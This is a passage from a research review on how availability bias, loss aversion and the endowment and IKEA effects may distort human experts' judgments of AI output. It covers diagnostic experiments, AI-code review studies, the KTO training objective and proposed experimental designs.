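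It is also unclear whether the extra tests were a mistake. One patient's embolism is almost no evidence that the next patient has one, since the condition isn't contagious. But physicians who had been testing too few patients might have needed the reminder. Ly could not settle this by checking whether the extra tests found fewer embolisms, because the period before the diagnosis contained no embolisms by definition.

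Experiments with written cases can show whether remembering an earlier case distorts the next diagnosis, because the researchers know the right answer. *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010) describes a 2009 experiment in which Sílvia Mamede and colleagues in Rotterdam tested 36 internal medicine residents, who are qualified doctors training as specialists. The residents first assessed the diagnoses given for six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had a different correct diagnosis.

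The second-year residents did worse on the four lookalike cases than on the other cases, and gave the earlier diagnosis twice as often as they otherwise would have. The first-year residents did better on the lookalikes. Across both years combined, the earlier cases made no difference to accuracy.

Two further experiments measured accuracy in much the same way. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry about a disease and diagnosed cases six hours later, in what seemed to be an unrelated study. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, tested 91 Brazilian residents. A week beforehand, all of them had practised telling similar diseases apart, but only some had practised on the diseases that the experiment would later try to make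 them confuse. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the maximum score:

| Residents | Number | Accuracy without a similar earlier case | Accuracy after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam, first year | 18 | 36% | 51% |
| Rotterdam, second year | 18 | 55% | 39% |
| Readers of a Wikipedia entry | 38 | 70% | 56% |
| Brazil, no relevant practice | 47 | 41% | 24% |
| Brazil, relevant practice | 44 | 36% | 40% |

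The Wikipedia result is the clearest example of a bias, since an encyclopedia entry chosen by researchers is no evidence about a doctor's next patient. The falls of 14 to 17 percentage points in three of the groups are large. But the Brazilian experiment found no significant effect across all 91 residents, and two other experiments found none overall. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021) followed the 2009 procedure with 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States. Residents who had seen a similar case were not significantly more likely to repeat its diagnosis. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020) found the same with 62 Dutch residents.

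Knowledge may explain some of the inconsistency. The Brazilian residents who had practised distinguishing the relevant diseases resisted the lookalikes. In the Dutch experiment with 62 residents, those who knew less about the distinguishing symptoms tended to repeat the earlier diagnosis more after seeing a similar case (p = 0.06), while those who knew more did not. Experts who know how a correct answer differs from a plausible wrong one may therefore be fairly safe from this bias. This explanation fits the 2009 experiment less well, because the more senior residents made the errors there.

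### Programmers after an AI's mistake

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested 36 people judging AI output. All could program in Python, but only seven called themselves advanced, and six called themselves beginners. Each completed six short tasks in which an AI coding agent wrote a function and the participant decided when it was ready to hand over. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent, and run a set of automatic checks that the code had to pass.

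The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a silent defect in another and failed visibly in the third. Code with a silent defect passed the automatic checks but broke one of the stated requirements. Code that failed visibly did not pass the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. The order of the three types varied between participants, but each participant had the same order in both rounds. The researchers told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions, and showed participants their results after the first round.

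In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds. The silent defect made the code ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. Their success varied with what had come before:

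| Position of the silent defect within its round | Participants | Defects fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the visible failure | 18 | 14 of 36 | 39% |
| Directly after the visible failure | 12 | 12 of 24 | 50% |
| After the visible failure, with a correct task in between | 6 | 1 of 11 | 9% |

The gap between 50% and 9% fits the idea that a recent failure makes another seem likely, and that a single success is enough to make people stop thinking about that failure. Dissanayake and colleagues found that the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after they adjusted for task difficulty.

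The overall comparison, however, showed no effect of seeing a failure. Participants fixed 38.9% of silent defects before the visible failure and 40% of those after it. (The last two rows of the table add up to 13 of 35, or 37%, so one success is missing from the breakdown.) The rate directly after a failure was only 11 points higher than the rate before one, a difference that chance could easily produce. Only the very low rate after a correct task stands out, and it comes from six people.

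The "before" group is also a poor baseline. By the second round, everyone had encountered a visible failure and seen their first-round results, so half of the defects in that group also came after a failure.

Memory is only one of several possible explanations for the 9%. Each participant did the tasks in only one order, so six careless or unlucky people could have produced the result. In that order, the silent defect was always the last task of the round, when participants may have been tired or keen to finish. The defects also differed in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, and an adjustment based on about 12 attempts per task can only partly correct for this. Some participants were probably thinking about the experiment rather than the agent. One who had failed a task in the first round said it suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Dissanayake and colleagues call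 the sequence result suggestive.

Their evidence on confidence is stronger. Participants missed or failed to fix 43 silent defects, and in 34 of these cases (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for unfixed ones. In the second, it was 4.22 and 3.94. Seeing their first-round results hardly changed how confident participants were.

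People this sure of faulty work will remember it as good. In ordinary use, nobody shows reviewers their results, so the participants would have remembered most of the work with these silent defects as successful.

A reminder that the agent can fail doesn't guarantee that people will find the next fault. Participants did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, but their tests produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35, and in five of those they didn't recognise it. They fixed more defects in the second round (51%, up from 28%). They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results better. Practice could explain this improvement as well as a memory of failure could.

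### Giving up on an algorithm after seeing it err

A single error can also make people stop using a system altogether. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) examined this in *Algorithm Aversion*, through five studies of laypeople who were making forecasts, not judging AI output. Participants predicted how well business students would do or how US states ranked for airline passengers. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts and the true results. Everyone then chose whether to tie a bonus to the model's future forecasts or to a person's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

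Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar errors. Availability can explain why seeing errors lowers confidence, but it explains the faster loss for the model only if a machine's errors are also easier to remember. People may expect machines to be nearly perfect and so find their errors more surprising. Loss aversion could also make an error count for more than a success, even if both were equally easy to recall.

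Later experiments have reproduced the sharper reaction to a machine's errors. Prahl and Van Swol (2017) found that after receiving bad advice, people reduced their use of a computer's advice more than a human's. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger and colleagues, 2021) found no difference in how much people relied on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers, but people who had seen both kinds of adviser err relied less on the algorithm. This effect was offset when people were shown that the adviser could learn from experience.

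Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what looks like the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. But these participants had mostly not seen the algorithm make mistakes, so both results can be true. People may start out trusting algorithms and quickly lose that trust when they see errors. Professional forecasters in the same research gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

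Beck and colleagues found no reaction among crowdworkers to three wrong opening figures, which is harder to reconcile with algorithm aversion. But the crowdworkers may have overlooked the errors, whereas Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's participants saw the correct results, which made errors hard to miss. Experts who grade AI output without an answer key are more like the crowdworkers, so they may react strongly to the errors they notice and not at all to the rest.

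### When recent cases deserve more weight

An expert might reply that paying attention to recent failures is good sense. Developers replace their models every few months and sometimes change them without notice, so last year's record may be a poor guide to today's model. According to Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), Pauker and Wong made a related point about medicine in an editorial on the 2009 experiment. They wrote that it remained unclear how to tell when a useful shortcut such as availability becomes a harmful bias.

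The reply is right that one failure can justify a large change of opinion. Suppose an expert has seen a failures in n outputs and then sees another failure. A simple estimate of the failure rate is now

(a + 1)/(n + 1)

If the model hasn't changed, one more failure turns 4 failures in 200 outputs into 5 in 201, and the estimated failure rate rises from 2% to 2.5%. If the developer replaced the model yesterday, the expert might give the old record only as much weight as ten outputs from the new model. At the old rate, those ten outputs would contain 0.2 failures. After one failure by the new model, the estimate is 1.2/11, or about 11%.

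But a change of model justifies giving more weight to all recent outputs, including the dull, correct ones. If the new model follows its failure with 20 good answers, the estimated failure rate should fall to 1.2/31, or about 4%. An expert who still puts it at 11% because the failure was striking is ignoring those 20 answers.

Researchers could separate learning from bias by varying how memorable a failure is while keeping its relevance the same. They might show one group of experts a wrong drug dose in a plain table, and another group the same dose with a vivid account of a patient it would have harmed. The error is equally strong evidence about the model in both cases, so if the second group then estimates a higher failure rate for the model, memorability has caused the difference.

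The reverse test varies the relevance of the failure. A failure by a model that the developer has since withdrawn should affect an expert's opinion of its replacement less than a failure by the replacement itself. If the two have the same effect, the expert is responding to the memory of the failure and ignoring its relevance. The residents failed an extreme version of this test in the experiment with the Wikipedia entry, where the information had no relevance at all.

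Timing can also help distinguish availability from learning, because what an expert has learned about a model remains true until the model changes, whereas a memory fades or gives way to newer ones. Suppose a programmer expects one faulty output in ten, gives that expectation the weight of ten outputs, and then sees a failure. The estimate rises to 2/11, or 18%, and after one correct output it falls only to 2/12, or 17%. Someone learning this way would hardly relax after a single success, so if the drop from 50% to 9% in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment is real, learning about the agent's failure rate can't account for it.

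Researchers could also show experts a running tally, such as "4 failures in 200 outputs", before asking them to estimate a model's failure rate. Experts who had relied on memory only because they had no better evidence should then give estimates close to 2%. If a recent, striking failure still raises their estimates, and the model has not changed, they no longer have a good reason to give that failure extra weight.

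Seeding errors into the outputs under review would show how a remembered failure affects an expert's judgment. If the expert has learned from an invented citation, their sensitivity to that kind of error should rise. If they have only become more suspicious, they would reject more of everything, including sound work, and only their criterion (the threshold for rejecting) would shift.

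## Loss aversion: when a new error weighs more than an equal improvement

An expert who reviews a revised output often remembers the earlier version and uses it as a reference point, counting each improvement as a gain and each new fault as a loss. A loss-averse reviewer, who gives losses more weight than equal gains, might reject a revision that removes more faults than it introduces.

### Prospect theory's value function

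Loss aversion is part of prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 to explain how people choose between gambles. In their 1992 version of the theory, a change of x from the reference point has the value

v(x) = x^α if x ≥ 0

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α if x < 0

The loss weight λ is 1 for someone who treats gains and losses alike, and higher for someone who is loss averse. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were 2.25 for λ and 0.88 for the exponent α. An exponent below 1 means that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before, which is called diminishing sensitivity. The average results in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025), which covers 166 papers, fit this pattern.

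Suppose an AI agent revises a literature review, fixing three faults and adding two new ones, all equally serious. If each fault is one unit, the fixes are worth 3^0.88 = 2.63 and the new faults, with a loss weight of 2.25, are worth −2.25 × 2^0.88 = −4.14. The total is −1.51, so the reviewer judges the revision to be worse, although it has one fault fewer. The reviewer would judge it to be better if the loss weight were below 2.63/1.84, or about 1.43.

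This result assumes that the reviewer values the fixes and the new faults separately. A reviewer who first cancels two of the fixes against the two new faults is left with a gain of one fix, and prefers the revision however heavily they weigh losses.

The effect of loss aversion also depends on the reference point. Suppose the old version had five faults and the new one has four, and the reviewer compares both with a faultless review. The old version is a loss of 9.27 and the new one a loss of 7.62. The loss weight multiplies both numbers, so it can't change which version rates better. Loss aversion should therefore matter most when reviewers know which version came first, and less in a blind comparison, unless they treat the output they read first as the reference point.

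### Estimates of the loss weight

The figure of 2.25 comes from 25 graduate students who made hypothetical choices between lotteries. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955 (95% interval 1.820 to 2.102). The estimates vary widely. In the working-paper version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), the median of the raw estimates was 1.69, lower than the mean because a few very high values pulled the mean up. About 83% of the studies used money as the reward.

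The working paper also describes two smaller meta-analyses with lower estimates. Walasek and colleagues reanalysed the original data from 17 articles about gambles and found an average of 1.31. Neumann and Böckenholt examined consumers' brand choices and found 1.49, or 1.73 in a model that accounted for differences between the estimates. Unpublished studies in their sample showed less loss aversion than published ones, which suggests publication bias.

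These differences are large enough to change the verdict on the revised literature review. The table keeps the exponent at 0.88 and varies only the loss weight:

| Source of the loss weight | Loss weight | Value of two new faults | Value of the whole revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 students, 1992 | 2.25 | −4.14 | −1.51 |
| Brown and colleagues, mean | 1.955 | −3.60 | −0.97 |
| Brown and colleagues, raw median | 1.69 | −3.11 | −0.48 |
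| Brand choices | 1.49 | −2.74 | −0.11 |
| Reanalysed gambles | 1.31 | −2.41 | +0.22 |
| No loss aversion | 1 | −1.84 | +0.79 |

A large replication in 2020 strengthens the case for prospect theory in general but doesn't show how heavily people weigh losses. Researchers put 17 of the choices from the 1979 study to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results replicated for 94% of the choices, although most effects were smaller than in the original. People sometimes take this as support for loss aversion, but the replication tested six other effects, such as the preference for a certain gain over a larger risky one.

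### The dispute over whether loss aversion exists

Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argue that losses do not generally outweigh gains. One of their objections is that many experiments confuse loss aversion with a preference for leaving things as they are. Someone who turns down a gamble avoids a possible loss, but also avoids acting. In *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy*, published in Scientific American, Gal adds that price rises do not affect consumers more than price cuts do, and that warnings about losses are no more persuasive than promises of gains.

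Two replies appeared with the article when a journal published it in 2018. In *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth* (2018), Simonson and Kivetz consider the conclusion overstated and dispute some of the evidence, but think the overall message is worthwhile. In the other reply, which shares the article's main title, *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018), Higgins and Liberman argue that people do not always see the status quo as neutral and may use several reference points at once. For example, a reviewer might compare a revision with both the old version and what a colleague would have written, and count it as a gain against one and a loss against the other.

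Gal and Rucker's objection applies to approving AI output. When a maintainer rejects an agent's code change, the old code stays in place. The maintainer may have given the new faults too much weight, or may prefer code that already works to code that might not. A record of approvals and rejections isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Small stakes

Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, answered the critics with data from 17,720 people. In four surveys of American households, people considered investments with an equal chance of a fixed gain or a loss that varied between investments. The median loss weight was 2.0. Only about 5% would risk $20 to win $20. Even among millionaires, only 21% would risk $15 to win $20.

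Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, argue that the design of the questions inflated these estimates. In three of the surveys, people could win $100 or lose $10, $25, $50 or $100. Since no loss was larger than the gain, the answers could reveal strong loss aversion but not a greater weight on gains. Zeif and Yechiam calculate that random answers would give an average loss weight of about 3.5.

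They then offered a $6 gain with losses from $4 to $8, in random order. About 51% of participants accepted the even bet, and the average loss weight was 0.92. With balanced lists and larger sums, the weight was 1.16 for average losses of $40 and 1.54 for $100. These choices were hypothetical, but that doesn't explain the disagreement, because the choices in Mrkva and colleagues' household surveys were hypothetical too.

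If loss aversion requires high stakes, it should be weak when an expert rates hundreds of outputs for a fixed fee. At a loss weight of 1.16, the revised literature review is an improvement worth 0.49. Approving software for a hospital involves much higher stakes, but patients bear most of the risk. The gambling experiments provide little evidence about how people weigh losses that fall on someone else.

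### Students, professionals and the general public

Loss aversion also varies between people. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, used real payments to study 3,000 American adults across three samples. About half were loss tolerant, meaning they gave losses less weight than gains. In one sample, 60% accepted an equal chance of winning $10 or losing $12, compared with 28% of university students.

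Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability. Chapman and colleagues also surveyed 87 experts, mostly to see whether they could predict the results, and only 10% said they would accept the bet. If professionals who evaluate AI output resemble these groups, they may be more loss averse than the general public, and experiments on lay raters could understate the bias.

Mrkva and colleagues, by contrast, found that better-educated people were slightly less loss averse (d = −0.17). Chapman and colleagues' evidence is more convincing on this point because their participants could win or lose real money and could show loss tolerance by accepting unfavourable bets. In the household surveys, less educated people might have looked more loss averse because they answered more randomly.

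Knowledge of the subject may matter more for loss aversion than general education. Mrkva and colleagues interviewed 360 European car buyers about features such as safety, comfort and fuel economy. Buyers who said they knew a lot about a feature were less loss averse about it (d = −0.42), but the association with loss aversion for other features was much weaker. Even the most knowledgeable group gave losses more weight than gains. The study estimated loss aversion by comparing buying prices with selling prices, which ownership can also affect.

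Mrkva and colleagues report that earlier studies of experienced people gave mixed results. Experienced dealers in trading cards were less loss averse than inexperienced ones, but experienced stock and option traders were more loss averse than beginners. Professional golfers, including Tiger Woods, showed loss aversion when putting. So expertise doesn't reliably remove the effect, but none of these people were judging the quality of work.

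### Choices and ratings

Most of this evidence comes from choices, but experts often score AI output instead. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, note that evidence of loss aversion is weaker when people rate how an outcome would feel than when they choose between outcomes. They based their experiment on a human one in which people rated gains and losses of the same size about equally strongly. Loss aversion might therefore distort a decision to approve a revision more than it distorts a score out of 10.

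Their own participants were language models, which developers often use in place of human raters. When nine models rated winning or losing small sums one at a time, eight rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini-3-flash gave large gains almost the maximum rating but rated large losses only about halfway to the minimum. The difference largely disappeared when two of the models rated many outcomes together. An automated grader may therefore not share a human grader's asymmetry, and any asymmetry it does have may depend on whether it sees outputs one at a time or together. The models rated only money and share prices, so it is unknown whether the same is true of faults in a text.

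### A value function for training models

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is a training method that borrows prospect theory's value function (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, *KTO*, 2024). It learns from outputs labelled desirable or undesirable, such as answers that users have marked with a thumbs up or down, whereas many other methods need pairs of outputs and a judgment of which is better.

KTO first measures how much training has changed the probability of an output y in response to a prompt x:

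r = ln[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π_θ is the output's probability under the model being trained, and π_ref is its probability under a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training. If r is positive, training has made the output more likely.

The reference point, z₀, is the average value of r across the outputs that the model being trained would produce. Calculating it exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates it by pairing prompts with outputs that belong to other prompts, and sets it to zero if the estimate is negative. The value of an example is then

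v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if the output is desirable

v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if the output is undesirable

The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. It replaces the power function in prospect theory, which made training numerically unstable. β controls how quickly the curve levels off, and λ_D and λ_U are separate weights for desirable and undesirable outputs. Training minimises the average of λ_D − v over desirable outputs and λ_U − v over undesirable ones. (This "loss" is a measure of error and has nothing to do with losses in prospect theory.)

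Suppose β is 0.1, both weights are 1, and an output's r is 10 above the reference point. If the output is labeled "desirable", its value is σ(1) = 0.73 and its training loss is 0.27. If it is labeled "undesirable", its value is σ(−1) = 0.27 and its training loss is 0.73. Training pushes the output's probability up in the first case and down in the second, with equal strength because the curve is equally steep at both points. Raising λ_U, the weight on undesirable outputs, to 2 doubles the downward push.

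KTO matched or outperformed DPO, a popular method that learns from pairs, on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 40.0% for the same model trained with DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that such methods work partly because they reflect human biases.

But loss aversion can't explain this success, because desirable and undesirable outputs both had a weight of 1. When the researchers halved λ_D, so that undesirable outputs counted twice as much as desirable ones, the GSM8K score fell to 47.0%. Scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6% to 30.5%, though scores on a programming test rose slightly. After correcting for unequal numbers of examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving desirable outputs between 1 and 1.5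 times the weight of undesirable ones.

Even if weighting undesirable outputs more heavily had worked best, that would not have shown that human raters are loss averse. A weight can improve a test score by making training more stable or by compensating for unbalanced data. The feedback in this comparison was synthetic, so the method wasn't fitting the preferences of human raters. KTO also largely ignores examples that seem far too easy or too hard, which protects it from some labelling mistakes.

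Ethayarajh and colleagues also compared a wider family of methods, including DPO and KTO, with methods outside it. Those in the family did as well or better, but membership doesn't require loss aversion. It requires a reference point and a value that never falls as r rises, and a function that treats gains and losses alike can meet both conditions. Ethayarajh and colleagues doubt that a value function for monetary gambles describes how people judge text. To test whether it does, researchers would need to vary the faults in outputs and fit value functions to raters' judgments of them.

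### Tests on AI output

If people are loss averse about AI output, we should expect an update that replaces one ability with an equally useful one to anger them more than it pleases them. We should also expect reviewers to deduct more for a fault that a revision introduces than they would add for fixing the same fault. Direct tests of these predictions are hard to find, so the size of any such effect in expert evaluation is unknown.

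Complaints after an update could outnumber compliments even if nobody was loss averse, so counting complaints would not be a good test of loss aversion. People who built their work around an ability notice immediately when it disappears and have to spend time rebuilding that work, while people who would benefit from a new ability may not know it exists.

Comparing penalties for added and omitted content has a similar problem, because reviewers can only penalise the errors they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 51% of false positives, where the AI reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of false negatives, where it missed something that was. Even if experts deducted the same amount for every error they caught, the average deduction would be about 1.3 times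 as large for false positives as for false negatives. Researchers could easily mistake this gap for a heavier penalty for invented content.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) proposes that people's standards rise as they get used to better AI, so they judge an unchanged model more harshly. The paper considers Arena, a site where people vote on AI answers. Harsher verdicts there might instead come from a change in who votes, with each person's standards staying the same. If standards do rise, the reference point moves, and an answer that once exceeded expectations can start to fall short of them. A loss-averse judge would weigh that shortfall more heavily than an equal gain.

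Researchers could test for loss aversion by switching which of two versions is labelled as current. Suppose output A has three faults and output B has two different ones. One group learns that A is the current version and B the proposed revision, while another group learns the opposite. A third group compares them without labels. The revision removes each fault (a gain) for one labelled group and introduces it (a loss) for the other, so differences in how serious the faults are can't explain a general preference for the current version.

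If the faults are equally serious, reviewers who count them will choose B in every group. Reviewers with a loss weight of 2.25 will keep whichever version is current. They will reject the change from A to B for the reasons given earlier, and the change from B to A because the loss of 5.92 exceeds the gain of 1.84. A dislike of change would produce the same choices. To distinguish it from loss aversion, researchers should add a condition in which reviewers must replace the current version with one of two revisions.

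### When an error really does cost more

A reviewer can penalize an error heavily without being loss averse. Suppose a revised medical answer adds three useful explanations but gives ten times the correct dose of a drug. The reviewer should reject it because the wrong dose could kill someone, and that risk outweighs the benefit of the explanations.

Reviewers can rightly weigh some types of error more than others, but a loss-averse reviewer also weighs introducing an error more than correcting the same one. If a missing explanation is worth 1 point and a wrong dose matters 50 times as much, an unbiased reviewer deducts 50 points when a revision introduces the wrong dose and adds 50 when a revision corrects it. A reviewer with a loss weight of 2 also adds 50 for the correction but deducts 100 for the new error. If an experiment only introduces errors, researchers can't tell whether a large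 deduction comes from loss aversion or from the reviewer considering the error more serious.

People seem to consider the danger an error creates. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that looked for people near railway tracks. They gave the lowest ratings, averaging 44.8, when it missed people on the tracks directly in front of the train. This is a sensible response to danger, and loss aversion isn't needed to explain it. Their similar ratings for an AI that missed people in 3, 4 to 9 or 10 images (66.9, 68.4 and 62.8) are harder to justify, though diminishing sensitivity might explain them.

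Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that undesirable outputs may deserve more weight in training when the aim is to prevent toxic text. Here too, a developer can justify the extra weight by the harm such text does, whether or not raters are loss averse.

A reviewer can also have good reason to treat new faults more seriously than old ones. Users may already know the old faults and have ways to work around them, and new faults can suggest others that the reviewer has missed. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors overall. If a reviewer of the literature review catches the same share, two visible new faults suggest a total of about 4.5 new faults. That is more than the three the revision fixed, so if users had already found all the old faults, the reviewer would be right to reject the revision. An experiment on loss aversion should therefore tell reviewers that they are seeing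 every fault in both versions.

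## The endowment effect: judging work one owns or helped to make

A programmer who has spent an afternoon prompting an AI agent often also decides whether its code is good enough to use. The endowment effect, valuing a thing more because one owns it, could make that programmer too lenient. The usual explanation is loss aversion, since people feel the loss of giving up something they own more strongly than the gain of acquiring the same thing.

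### Mugs, tokens and chocolate

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave a coffee mug to every second student in a class of 44. The owners stated the prices at which they would sell, and the other students stated the prices at which they would buy. Because only seating decided who got a mug, the students who liked mugs most should have been spread evenly between the two groups. About 11 of the 22 mugs should therefore have changed hands in each round. Over four rounds, the students made 9 trades instead of the expected 44. The median selling price was $5.25, and the median buying price was between $2.25 and $2.75.

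The same students had just traded tokens that the researchers would redeem for a stated amount of cash. They traded as many tokens as expected, so the trading rules alone can't explain why they traded so few mugs.

Two further experiments added choosers, who had no mug and decided at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. The median values were as follows:

| Group | 77 students | 117 students |
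|---|---|---|
| Sellers | $7.12 | $7.00 |
| Choosers | $3.12 | $3.50 |
| Buyers | $2.87 | $2.00 |

Sellers and choosers would both go home with either a mug or cash, but sellers valued the mug at least twice as highly as choosers did. This suggests that the gap comes mainly from sellers' reluctance to part with the mug.

Kahneman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Knetsch that involved no prices. When students could choose between a mug and a bar of Swiss chocolate, 56% took the mug. Among students who started with a mug and could swap it for chocolate, 89% kept it. Only 10% of those who started with the chocolate swapped it for a mug.

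A preference for the status quo could produce the same result. If an editor keeps a stranger's draft because it is the current version, ownership is not the cause.

### The dispute over procedure

In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* (2005), Plott and Zeiler objected that participants may misunderstand how researchers elicit prices. People used to haggling might ask for more than they would accept, even when the rules give them no reason to. The gap between buying and selling prices for mugs disappeared when Plott and Zeiler used procedures designed to prevent such misunderstandings.

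The token trades answer the simplest version of this objection, because the students traded tokens normally under the same rules. But each token had its value printed on it, and haggling habits may matter more when people have to work out what a thing is worth to them.

Isoni, Loomes and Sugden reassessed the finding with new data. They also found no gap for mugs, but the same procedures produced a significant and persistent gap for lotteries. In their 2011 reply, Plott and Zeiler maintained that researchers can make the gap for ordinary goods appear or disappear by changing the procedure. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, then failed to replicate the original result.

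The gap is therefore easy to produce, but researchers still dispute how much of it comes from ownership. Experts who score AI output don't name prices, so they can't misunderstand a pricing procedure. For the same reason, we can't infer much from a two-to-one price ratio about how many points an owner would add to a score.

### When labour adds value

People may also overvalue a thing because they worked on it. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) called this the IKEA effect, after the furniture company whose customers assemble what they buy. In their first experiment, students who had assembled a plain storage box bid an average of $0.78 for it, while students who had inspected an identical assembled box bid $0.48.

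In another experiment, beginners folded origami frogs and cranes and bid an average of $0.23 for their own work. Other people, without knowing who had made the figures or what the makers had bid, offered $0.05 for them. Another group offered $0.27 for figures made by experienced folders, so the beginners valued their own work about as highly as outsiders valued experts' work.

A person may bid high on a clumsy frog just to keep it as a souvenir, so high bids don't prove that the makers misjudged quality. To check, Norton and colleagues asked 14 more students to fold cranes, bid on them and guess what an average student would bid. The mean bid was $0.19 and the mean guess was $0.21. This small test is closer to expert evaluation than the bids alone, because it measures what makers believe their work is worth to others.

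A third experiment, with 118 students, separated labour from mere possession. The students worked in pairs, and each received a different small Lego set. Some got theirs already built, some built it, and some built it and then took it apart. Everyone bid on both sets:

| What the student did | Mean bid for own set | Mean bid for partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received it built | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| Built it | $0.84 | $0.42 |
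| Built it and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

Only the students who had built a set and left it intact bid significantly more for their own set than for someone else's. Those who took theirs apart had handled it for longer, so the time spent handling a set doesn't explain the result. In a similar experiment, students who finished a box bid $1.46 for it, while those who had to stop two steps early bid $0.59. The effect seems to depend on completing the work, so an expert who gave up on an unsatisfactory output probably won't overvalue it.

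### Two predictions for AI work

If these effects carry over to AI output, they predict errors in opposite directions:

- An expert who prompted or edited an AI's output will overrate it.
- An expert who wrote the original draft will underrate an AI's revision of it, because each deleted sentence is a loss.

The second error should be larger. Kahneman and colleagues expected little endowment effect for things the owner can easily replace, and an expert can replace an AI's output by running the prompt again. The expert's own draft took more labour and is harder to replace. But these predictions are inferences from studies of consumer goods, and nearly all the people who valued the mugs, boxes and Lego sets were students.

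Researchers could test the first prediction by giving pairs of experts the same assignment. Each expert prompts an AI for a report, edits it, and then scores both reports. Outside experts score them too, without knowing who produced them. The effect of having made a report is then

E = (M_own − O_own) − (M_partner − O_partner)

where M is the maker's score and O is the outsiders' average score for the same report. Suppose an expert gives their own report 80 and their partner's 70, and the outsiders give them 72 and 68. The expert is 8 points above the outsiders on one report and 2 on the other, so E is 6. The subtraction removes the expert's general generosity.

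Some of those 6 points might reflect taste. Experts edit a report to suit their own standards, and may think it better for that reason. Researchers can rule this out by assigning ownership at random. Every expert writes a prompt for the same assignment, then reads one of the resulting reports. The researchers tell half of the experts that the report came from their own prompt, and the rest that it came from a colleague's. If those told it was their own give higher scores, that belief caused the difference, and comparing both groups' scores with the blind outside scores shows which group was more accurate. Asking some experts in each group to edit the report before scoring it would measure the added effect of labour.

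To test the second prediction, each expert writes a draft and an AI revises it. Each expert then compares the draft and revision of either their own text or a colleague's, assigned at random, while outsiders compare the same pairs blind. Suppose outsiders and experts judging a colleague's text both prefer the revision in 60% of pairs, but only 40% of authors prefer the revision of their own text. A status quo preference or a dislike of AI would affect both groups of experts, so neither can explain the 20-point gap.

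But authors may have a good reason to object. They know what they meant, and might notice that the AI has changed "may cause" to "causes". The researchers should therefore ask everyone who rejects a revision to name its faults, and have outsiders check whether those faults are real.

### A competition for AI-made images

In the closest existing experiment, laypeople judged images. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2024), in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, ran an online art competition with 432 participants. Some made images with DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator, submitted their favourite and scored it from 0 to 10. Others scored the same images, and the makers of the ten highest-rated images each won $25.

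Makers rated their own images more favourably than others did, and the difference was especially clear in the scores that decided the prizes. This is weak evidence of misjudgment, because makers who wanted the $25 prize had a reason to exaggerate. Makers also gave themselves more credit for creativity and effort, in ratings that earned them no money. But they knew how hard they had tried, while the other raters had to infer it from the prompts, the rejected images and the time spent.

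Surprisingly, makers were less likely than other raters to call the person who prompted the AI an author of the image. Lima and colleagues suggest that makers may have been wary of the liability that comes with authorship. People can apparently favour an AI-made work without claiming to be its author.

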